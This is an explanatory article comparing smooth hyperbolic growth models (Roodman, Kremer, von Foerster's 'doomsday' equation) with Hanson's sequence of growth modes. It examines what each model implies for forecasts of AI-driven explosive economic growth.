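# Smooth or episodic acceleration: how the choice of growth model affects forecasts of explosive growth

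## Two readings of the history of economic growth

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). That pace is very fast by historical standards, although the article calls it sluggish. For most of the ten thousand years since farming began, output grew by a small fraction of 1% a year, and before farming it barely grew at all.

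Economists and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how the world went from slow early growth to today's faster growth. Some see one long acceleration, in which growth picked up as the economy got larger. Others see long stretches of steady growth separated by a few jumps to a faster rate, most recently at the Industrial Revolution. The two accounts give different grounds for expecting growth to speed up again.

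### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation, and often for price differences between countries, so that a rise means more goods and services, not just higher prices. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), puts GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, about twice its level in 2000.

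The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. Over long spans, the doubling time is easier to picture. It is the time output takes to double at a constant growth rate g, and it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.1 times larger |
| 3% | about 23 years | 19 times larger |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 250 billion times larger |

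Explosive growth means growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), another Open Philanthropy study. It is roughly ten times the present rate, and Davidson concedes that it is far above any rate yet observed. The last cell of the table gives a reason to doubt that such growth could last a century, though even a decade of it would multiply output by nearly fourteen.

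Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose two economies start with an output of 1 and take 40 years to double for the first time. The first continues to double every 40 years, while each doubling in the second takes half as long as the one before.

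| Output | Exponential economy | Superexponential economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 0 | year 0 |
| 2 | year 40 | year 40 |
| 4 | year 80 | year 60 |
| 8 | year 120 | year 70 |
| 16 | year 160 | year 75 |
| 1,024 | year 400 | year 79.9 |

After 40 years the two economies are the same size. The superexponential economy has doubled ten times by year 79.9 and doubles infinitely many more times within the next month, so its output is infinite in year 80. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth never produces one, however high the rate.

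Nobody takes the infinity literally. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this sort to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since 1968. Roodman thinks an infinity marks the point where a model has left the range in which it is accurate, because something it neglects has begun to matter. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A singularity in a growth model may therefore indicate extreme acceleration ahead, or simply that the model has failed.

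### Foraging, farming and industry

A common way to divide the human past is by how people made their living. They foraged for some two million years, began to farm about ten thousand years ago, and started to industrialise a few centuries ago. The economist Robin Hanson gives rough doubling times for these three eras in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Era | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
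|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% |

The doubling time for foragers is based on growth from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. It measures population growth, and the farming figure largely does too. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so scholars estimate early GWP by multiplying a guess at population by a subsistence income. Roodman's series opens in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion. The doubling time for industry is more reliable, but it is short even by modern standards. At the IMF's growth figure of 3.1%, a doubling takes about 23 years.

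Despite the guesswork, nobody disputes that growth is far faster now than it was before 1700. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have ranged over five orders of magnitude, which rules out a constant rate throughout history. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the industrial phase seems to him indisputably the shortest and by far the fastest.

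The two readings differ on the millennia before industry. Davidson reports that in the data Roodman used, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rate therefore rose tenfold before industry existed. Hanson's table gives a single steady rate for the same millennia. He had fitted similar data in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), and he attributed the main misfits to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

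### One acceleration, several jumps, or a single transition

On the smooth reading, one unchanging rule makes growth accelerate as the economy gets larger. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2017) lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. He calls the acceleration tremendous but gradual. He argues that about half of history, measured in doublings instead of years, belongs to the rapid speed-ups around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so they no longer look exceptional. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. Roodman's model is a version of this reading with random shocks. The end of Christiano's list fits the smooth reading less well, because the doubling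 after 1975 takes 20 years again.

In the episodic reading of the same long rise, growth keeps a roughly steady rate for a long period, called a growth mode, and then jumps to a faster one. In an interview for a Motley Fool podcast, transcribed in Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests* (2016), Hanson said that growth within each age was steady and that each transition took less time than the old economy took to double. In his view, most inventions, even fire, writing and computers, raise output without changing the underlying growth rate, and only whatever lay behind agriculture and industry changed it. He expects another such jump, since there have been at least two.

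A third possibility is that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition that implies no later jump. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) found this at least as consistent with the evidence as a long-running acceleration. Many economists tell a similar story. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded that year's economics prize for work on innovation and growth, it described stagnant living standards as the norm for most of history and sustained growth as an achievement of the last two centuries. Total output can still rise with population while living standards stagnate. Joel Mokyr, one of the winners, attributes the change to people learning why techniques worked as well as that they worked, which allowed one invention to build on another. Neither this kind of explanation nor the record since gives any particular reason to expect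 a second change on the same scale. Davidson notes that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

The one-off and episodic readings can match on every data point since 1500 and still lead to different forecasts, because they differ on whether the Industrial Revolution is a kind of event that recurs. Davidson argues that anyone who says it is not has to explain why growth stepped up in the past but will not do so again. The arrival of farming makes that harder, because it looks like an earlier event of the same kind. Karnofsky allows that perfect data might show a mixture, with some periods of continuous acceleration and others closer to distinct modes.

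### The demographic transition

Both sides appeal to the demographic transition, in which societies have fewer children as they grow richer. When food was scarce, extra output led to more people. Davidson dates the end of that link in developed countries to around 1880, and since then extra output has made people richer and better educated instead. Births have since fallen in most of the world. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), judge that global fertility is probably already below the level at which each generation replaces itself. They also find that the decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated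 women, so rising income cannot be the whole cause.

Defenders of the smooth reading use the demographic transition to explain why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. The feedback loop depended on population rising with output, which it no longer does, so they do not take recent steady growth as evidence that the loop never worked. Davidson argues that it could work again if AI systems took the place of the missing people. Sceptics can use the same fact to argue that the acceleration is over. AI Impacts points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, unless machines can substitute for human labour. Davidson also thinks stagnation is highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably slow the supply of new researchers.

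### What the choice of reading should change

A forecaster's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, which they can reach in two broad ways. Forecasters taking the outside view use the statistics of past cases and set aside the details of the present one, for example by counting past jumps in growth and working out how often they occur. Those taking the inside view reason from the causes at work now, such as falling birth rates or the range of jobs that AI can do. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, warned against making too much of the distinction and observed that the smooth and episodic models are both arguably outside views. Both models are based on the same history but differ in which of its patterns they assume will repeat.

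Under the smooth reading, the past trend can be extrapolated, and Davidson finds that many simple curves fitted to the long-run data put explosive growth only a few decades away. The one-off reading gives no such forecast, so the case for explosive growth has to rest on the inside view. The implications of the episodic reading are less clear, because growth does not rise steadily but multiplies many times over whenever a jump comes. Writers disagree about how much this reading should lower expectations of explosive growth. Garfinkel concluded from his review that there is less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed. Karnofsky thought his own arguments would be "some amount weaker" if history turned out to be a series of modes. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that an episodic past need not, in itself, change the odds of a singularity.

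## The smooth model: growth that rises with the size of the economy

In the smooth model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and nothing else. With Y for GWP and g for its growth rate, the rule is

g = sY^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly growth rises with size. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at any size, so the economy grows exponentially. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles in size. Roodman estimates that B was 0.55 over the past 12,000 years, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, for example from 3% to 4.4%.

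### How the equation leads to a date

If B is above 0, output goes to infinity in a finite time. This is easiest to see by following 1/g, the reciprocal of the growth rate.

1. Taking logarithms of the rule gives ln g = ln s + B ln Y.
2. ln Y rises by g a year, so ln g rises by Bg a year.
3. If ln g rises by Bg a year, g itself rises by Bg² a year.
4. If g rises by Bg² a year, 1/g falls by B a year.

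Since 1/g falls by the same amount every year, it reaches zero after 1/(Bg) years, when the growth rate and output both become infinite.

The full solution appears in the technical paper behind the Open Philanthropy essay, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Under the rule, output increases by sY^(1+B) a year, and an economy that starts at Y₀ follows

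Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = Y₀^(−B)/(sB). The starting growth rate g is sY₀^B, so this time equals 1/(Bg), as before. When B is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, which is why this is called hyperbolic growth. The economy in the earlier table that became infinite in year 80 has B = 1 and starts out growing at 1.25% a year.

At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3. With B = 1, it falls by 1 a year and reaches zero in about 33 years. With B = 0.55, it falls by 0.55 a year and takes about 61 years to reach zero.

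| Years from now | Growth, B = 0.55 | Output, B = 0.55 | Growth, B = 1 | Output, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1 | 3.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 1.4 | 4.3% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.1 | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 5.9% | 3.5 | 30% | 10 |
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.1 | infinite in year 33 | |
| 50 | 17% | 24 | | |
| 60 | 300% | 4,300 | | |

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the model with B = 0.55, growth of 3.00% rises to 3.05% after one year, a change that any recession or boom would hide, and to 4.5% after twenty years. It passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 55 years, when the economy is 66 times its present size. Output becomes infinite about six years after that.

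The time left, 1/(Bg), depends only on B and the current growth rate, g. The forecast date therefore stays fixed only if growth accelerates as the model predicts. If growth is still 3% next year, the time left will still be 61 years, so the date will be a year later. If growth has slowed, the date will move more than a year later.

This has happened over the past half-century. In Roodman's data, GWP grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s. With B = 0.55, a forecaster in 1970 who used that rate would have expected infinite output in about 2007. Growth of 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019 puts the date around 2070, and the 3.1% that the IMF expects for 2026 puts it in the mid-2080s.

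### Friday, 13 November 2026

The 1960 forecast of infinite population came from this equation, with population in place of output. Von Foerster made the forecast with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. The three argued that people can communicate, and so can act as one large coalition against nature, and that this coalition may become more effective as it grows. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts people with bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions but cannot think of ways to improve their conditions.

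Roodman points out that two separate populations that each grow at 2% a year also grow at 2% when counted as one, so exponential growth requires no contact between their members. With B above 0, the combined population grows faster than either half would alone. Some interaction between the members, such as copying one another's inventions, has to account for the difference.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. With t for the calendar year, the result was

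population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to B = 1.01, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The three also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date at which the curve reaches infinity to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

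They titled their *Science* paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says they chose the day because it was von Foerster's birthday.

For three decades the formula did well. The table compares it with the population figures in Roodman's data.

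| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

Population at first ran ahead of the prediction. In 1968, when growth peaked at 2.1% a year according to Roodman, the formula required only 1.7%. Stuart Umpleby could still publish a note in *Science* in 1987 with the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The lead lasted until about the halfway point to doomsday, in the early 1990s, as Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

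After that, actual population quickly fell behind the formula's predictions. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. In 2019 the formula required annual growth of nearly 13%, but population grew by 1.1%. On November 13, 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive, and many governments were worrying about low birth rates and shrinking workforces. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

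Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a news report on the original paper, explained that von Foerster did not believe that population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. When *Science* looked back at the paper in 2026, Rocha (2026) complained in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the journal had missed the joke. Rocha reads von Foerster as thinking that some control mechanism would keep population within bounds. The 1960 paper does propose one, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to a little above two children, though von Foerster and his coauthors expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. World fertility has since fallen to about that level, mostly without such a mechanism.

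The forecast is still a useful test of the method, whatever its inventors believed. The curve closely fitted two thousand years of data and then predicted population well for another thirty years. It failed because people's behaviour changed in a way that the earlier data would not have revealed. A curve for GWP could fail the same way, and a good fit to past data is only weak evidence that it won't.

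### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the equation a firmer economic basis in 1993. He started from Simon Kuznets's 1960 idea that a larger population contains more people of exceptional talent, and that everyone can benefit from their discoveries. By contrast, one person's use of land or food leaves less for others.

A simple version of Kremer's model has three parts. P is population and A is the level of technology.

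- **Output.** Y = A·P^α, with α below 1. The supply of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
- **Population.** People have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, so income per person always returns to the same level. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people, who are no richer than before.
- **Ideas.** Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, so technology grows at a rate proportional to P.

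These parts form the smooth model's feedback loop. Population's growth rate is proportional to technology's growth rate, which is proportional to population. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the smooth model with B = 1. As long as income per person stays at subsistence, GWP is population times a constant, so the same B applies to output.

Whether a feedback loop between people and ideas drives output to infinity by a particular date depends on the equations used. The general idea that people and ideas reinforce each other is compatible with either result. Kremer took his loop from the demographer Ronald Lee, who in 1988 described much the same process with different equations. Each doubling of the inputs adds a fixed amount to the growth rate in Lee's version but multiplies it by a fixed factor in Kremer's. Roodman notes that Lee's model can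 also accelerate without limit but never reaches a singularity.

Kremer also assembled population estimates going back a million years and compared growth in each period with population at its start. With data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, and another of his regressions gave 1.03. At B = 1.22, each doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by 2.3, and an economy now growing at 3% would become infinite in 27 years. But Kremer's data stop just before the worldwide fall in fertility. Roodman applied his own method to population data through 2019 and got 0.56. Because the methods also differ, the later data may not explain the whole gap.

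Extra output no longer brings extra people after the demographic transition, so Kremer's loop as he described it has stopped. Roodman studies a wider loop, in which output also pays for machines, education and research. He shows that if every input grows through reinvestment, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either shrinks toward zero or grows ever faster. Textbook growth models get steady growth by assuming that some input, such as the workforce or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

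This argument does support the smooth model, but only if every important input responds to output. Roodman finds that steady growth becomes possible again if some inputs grow independently of output, as population now seems to. Whether something else could replace population in the feedback loop matters more for the coming decades than how well the loop describes the Middle Ages.

Another objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman measures this with a number, φ. When φ is 0, a given amount of research spending adds the same amount to technology however advanced technology already is, and when φ is negative, it adds less as technology advances. His estimate of B for the past 12,000 years implies a φ of about 0.2, which is close to constant returns. American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest about −3, so each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research spending to an eighth.

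Even that does not remove the singularity. In Roodman's example economy, acceleration survives unless φ is below −9, though it becomes much slower. His approximate formula linking the two numbers, φ = 2B − 1/(2B), gives a B of about 0.15 when φ is −3. At 3% growth, 1/(Bg) is then about 220 years. A forecaster who trusts the recent research data over the long-run average could accept the smooth model's whole theory and still expect nothing unusual this century.

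Acceleration may also destroy something it depends on. In one of Roodman's simulations, production uses up natural resources. Output takes off as before, then collapses to zero.

### Adding chance to the model

The equation so far leaves out shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In the smooth model, a shock changes the size of the economy, which determines later growth. It is therefore a mistake to allow for shocks in the usual way, by fitting a smooth curve and treating each data point's distance from it as an error.

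If a plague halves output when growth is 3% and B is 0.55, growth falls to about 2% and the time left until output becomes infinite rises from 61 years to 89. In an exponential economy, the same plague would set output back by one doubling without changing the growth rate. A fortunate shock raises growth and shortens the time left, so two histories that start out identical can reach infinite output thousands of years apart.

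Roodman criticises Kremer's regression on this ground. It allows for a random error in each period's growth but ignores how that error affects growth in the rest of the period. To measure the effect, he simulated thousands of histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover B with Kremer's method and his own. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with his. He notes that theory guaranteed his method would do better, since he had used his own model to generate the data.

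His model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes from moment to moment when part of the change is random:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The left side is the change in output over a very short time dt. On the right, sY^(1+B) is the smooth model's growth from reinvestment. The term δY is a steady loss, since δ turns out to be negative, and represents the decay of whatever makes an economy productive. The last term is the random shock. In it, dW is a new random step at every moment, as in financial economists' models of share prices, and σ sets the size of the shocks, which grow in dollar terms with the economy.

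Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable when written in terms of Y^(−B) instead of Y. In the simple model, Y^(−B) is proportional to 1/g and falls in a straight line to zero. In the stochastic model, it drifts towards zero with random movements, and output explodes when it reaches zero. The equation for Y^(−B) has the same form as one used in finance to model interest rates, so its solutions were already known. They give the probability distribution of GWP at any later date, which lets Roodman choose the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed history most likely.

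### The data and the estimates

The population figures up to 1400 in Roodman's GWP series come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Most later population figures, and nearly all the estimates of income per person, come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's income estimates before 1500 cover only the years 1 and 1000. For other dates, Roodman assumes that income moved in line with population, and he admits this can be wrong. For example, income per person falls slightly in his series between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. To allow for the poor quality of the early data, he gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of the newest.

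He fitted the model to four versions of the series, two beginning in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version uses every year after 1950 and the other uses only one year in ten, plus 2019. The explosion dates are calculated from the 2019 level of GWP, and standard errors are in brackets.

| First year | Data after 1950 | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
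| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | every tenth year | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | every tenth year | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. He argues that technology spread differently before humans had language, so one equation should not have to cover both periods. He drops most of the annual data because economies tend to bounce back after a bad year and slow down after a good one. The model has no such tendency, so annual figures could bias its estimate of B downward. Both choices are reasonable, but keeping the annual data would move the projected explosion 26 years later.

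In the preferred version, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. Growth cannot level off at 2% or 3% because the model ties it to the size of the economy. Output can avoid exploding only if a long run of bad luck shrinks the economy to around $69 million, about a millionth of its present size, where decay outruns reinvestment. The probability is calculated assuming the equation is correct, so it is not evidence for the equation.

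Chance plays a much larger part when the model starts earlier. Roodman ran the preferred model forward from 10,000 BCE and found that some simulated histories explode by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. The median explosion year is 1527 CE. When he used the data from 1 million BCE instead, the economy began just below the level at which decay outweighs growth, and the model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. Roodman allows that our ancestors may have been very lucky or that the model may not apply that far back, and he considers it substantially incomplete in any case.

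### How sturdy the estimates are

The results depend little on the quality of the ancient data. When Roodman cut his earliest GWP figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, B fell from 0.55 to 0.49 and the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising the early figures in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043.

As another check, Roodman fitted the model to GWP estimates by the economist Brad De Long. These stop in 2000, so he ended his own series in the same year. De Long's data gave a B of 0.52 and a median explosion date of 2022, which has already passed. Roodman's series gave 0.60 and 2031, compared with 2047 when he included data up to 2019. Adding nineteen years of data therefore pushed the forecast back by sixteen years, much as the simple formula predicts for a period in which growth fails to accelerate.

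Fitting the model to other quantities produces less agreement. For population, the median explosion date is 2175. For GWP per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028. For income per person in France, which Roodman uses to represent the most advanced economies, the date is 2065. The per-person fits are poor. In both, the typical history starting from the earliest data explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman gives a good reason to trust the GWP results more: an economy can reinvest its output, but not income per person, which is only a ratio.

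Roodman also tested his model against exponential growth, which the data overwhelmingly reject. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the alternative assumed a single constant tendency to grow throughout history, which hardly anyone believes. The test did not include the smooth model's serious rival, a model with a few different growth rates in succession.

### Why 2047 is earlier than current growth implies

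With B = 0.55 and growth of about 3%, the simple formula puts the explosion about 60 years away, but Roodman's median date was only 28 years after his data ended. For the formula to give 28 years, growth would have to be about 6.5%. His published values of s and B imply a similar rate. With Y at the 2019 level of $73.6 trillion, sY^B gives growth of 7.1% a year, or 6.6% after correcting for the fact that fluctuating growth compounds more slowly than steady growth. In his data, however, GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by 3.6% a year over the preceding nine years.

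The discrepancy arises because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate. On the long-run trend, an economy of $73.6 trillion would be growing at more than 6%. In the model, the shortfall in actual growth is random variation, and forecast growth returns to the trend immediately.

It can do so because it assumes large random shocks to growth. With Roodman's estimate of σ, annual growth at the 2019 level of output should have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so a year at 2.9% is not unusual. But in his data, annual growth since 1950 has never been below −0.7% or above 7.3%. Roodman warns that the form he chose for the shocks may misjudge how random economic history is, and for recent decades it clearly overstates the randomness. He also finds that growth has been slower than the model predicts at all four of his data points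 since 1990, which is hard to explain by chance.

If the shortfall has a lasting cause, such as slower population growth, the observed growth rate is a better starting point than the model's estimate. With B kept at 0.55, starting from the growth rate of the 2010s moves the singularity from 2047 to about 2071, and starting from that of 2019 alone moves it to about 2082. Even these dates require growth to begin accelerating immediately.

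## The episodic model: a sequence of growth modes

In the smooth model, the forecast date moves later whenever growth fails to speed up. The episodic model fits the past half-century better, because steady growth is normal within a mode. But steady growth doesn't help predict when the next jump will come.

Roodman traces the idea of distinct upswings to François Meyer, who in 1947 identified four, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Edward Deevey's 1960 chart of a million years of population shows one wave each for toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson turned the idea into a formal model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he circulated in 1998 and revised in 2000. According to Roodman, he was also the first to study output instead of population over such a long span.

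### A sum of exponentials

In the May 2000 revision, Hanson started from De Long's preferred series for world output. He replaced its oldest population figures, which were forty-year-old speculation, with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. Combined with De Long's figure of 4 million for 10,000 BCE, these estimates imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years in the first interval and every 250,000 years in the second. The two rates are close, but two intervals are very little evidence that growth was steady for two million years.

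De Long's preferred series also allows for the value of new kinds of goods, which makes modern growth look faster. This adjustment reduces estimated prehistoric income per person, relative to today's, to just over a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponentials. Suppose a large economy that doubles every 900 years exists alongside a tiny one that doubles every 15 years. At first the large economy produces nearly everything, so total output grows slowly. Eventually the small one overtakes it, and total growth settles at the faster rate, even though neither economy's own growth rate has changed.

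Four exponential terms fitted the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%. Their doubling times were 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison gives the exponentials an advantage, because four of them have eight adjustable parameters, compared with two or three for a hyperbola. The hyperbola also left out random shocks, which in a smooth model alter all later growth.

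Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret. It became the largest term in 1730 and gave way to the 15-year term in 1903, and it seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry slow enough. The fit was visibly worse without it, so a simple sum of foraging, farming and industry makes the Industrial Revolution too abrupt.

### Fast and slow transitions

To let each transition have its own speed, Hanson combined the terms in a different way. Economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula to describe how easily one input can replace another. With x for the output of the old mode and y for that of the new one, it is

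C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and when a is infinite, C equals whichever of x and y is larger, so the switch is instant. As a falls towards 0, the transition slows without limit.

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode's weight is w = y^a / (x^a + y^a). The ratio w/(1 − w) equals (y/x)^a, so its growth rate is a times the difference between the two modes' growth rates. For w to rise from 10% to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes about 4.4 / (a × the difference in growth rates) years, since ln 81 is about 4.4.

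Hanson's three-mode fit has an average error of 1.7% and as many adjustable parameters as the four-term sum. The transition lengths in the table come from the formula above, and the other figures are Hanson's.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | a | Length of transition | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 | about 2,400 years | 7.6 |
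| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 0.094 | about 430 years | more than 9.2 |

The transition to farming was sharp relative to farming's own pace, taking fewer than three of farming's doubling times. Hanson explains this by arguing that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry's technology improved farming.

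Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. In this fit, the world economy is only halfway through a transition that began to affect growth in the sixteenth century, so growth should keep rising towards 11.6% a year even if no new mode appears.

For 2026, the fitted formula gives growth of about 5.9%, nearly twice the 3.1% that the IMF expects. De Long's allowance for new goods accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap. Hanson's preferred fit therefore has the same problem as Roodman's, which puts trend growth in 2019 above 6%. The four-term sum does somewhat better, because its industrial growth levels off at 4.7%.

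### What starts a new mode

Hanson points out that many activities grow faster than the economy for a while and then slow down, because the size of the economy limits them. In rare cases, one changes the economy so much that total growth rises to match its rate. A new growth mode should therefore exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth.

He found a possible example in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The 15-year figure matches the industrial doubling time in his four-term fit, though he considered this only weak evidence that science was the cause. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so anyone looking for a measure of science that matched was likely to find one.

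If faster growth was possible, something must have prevented it earlier. Hanson suggests that a mode may require an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode. In either case the growth rate depends on size, as in the smooth model, but it rises in steps. Averaged over whole steps, Hanson's figures correspond to a scale exponent B of about 0.9.

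### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson's forecast assumes that the amount output grows during a mode and the speedup from one mode to the next both vary without any trend. It therefore treats past values as samples of what to expect. Because human history provides so few of these values, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

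In the CES fit, foraging grew about 150 times faster than animal brains had, farming about 250 times faster than foraging, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

The narrow range makes the forecast look more certain than it is, because it comes from only three numbers, one of which is about brains. In the four-term sum, the same method gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A doubling time of 4 years means growth of 19% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, so another jump need not be explosive. However, the 1-year and 4-year figures both depend on the 58-year term, which Hanson could not interpret.

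His dates for the next transition vary more widely. Each date assumes that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes did.

| Fit and what it counts | Dates based on economic modes | Date based on brains |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum, doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the mode while it dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

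Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. The last row avoids this by starting the count in 2020, when industry becomes larger than the old economy in the CES fit. It then assumes a doubling every 6.3 years. At the present rate of one doubling every 23 years, the two economic dates in that row would be about 2195 and 2225.

Hanson tested both fits by predicting twentieth-century growth from data up to 1900 only. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth in output, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the middle of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the estimate based on the full data. Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

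By 1900, however, the industrial transition was well under way, so the test shows that the model could project a transition already in progress, but not whether anyone could foresee a new one. A harder test is to apply Hanson's rule in the farming era, when the only completed economic mode was foraging. If farming lasted 8.9 doublings, as foraging had, industry would become dominant in about 3230. If industry then sped growth up by as much as farming had, its doubling time would be 3.7 years. The date is about 1,200 years too late. The doubling time is several times shorter than the one observed, though it would have been a far better guess than no change.

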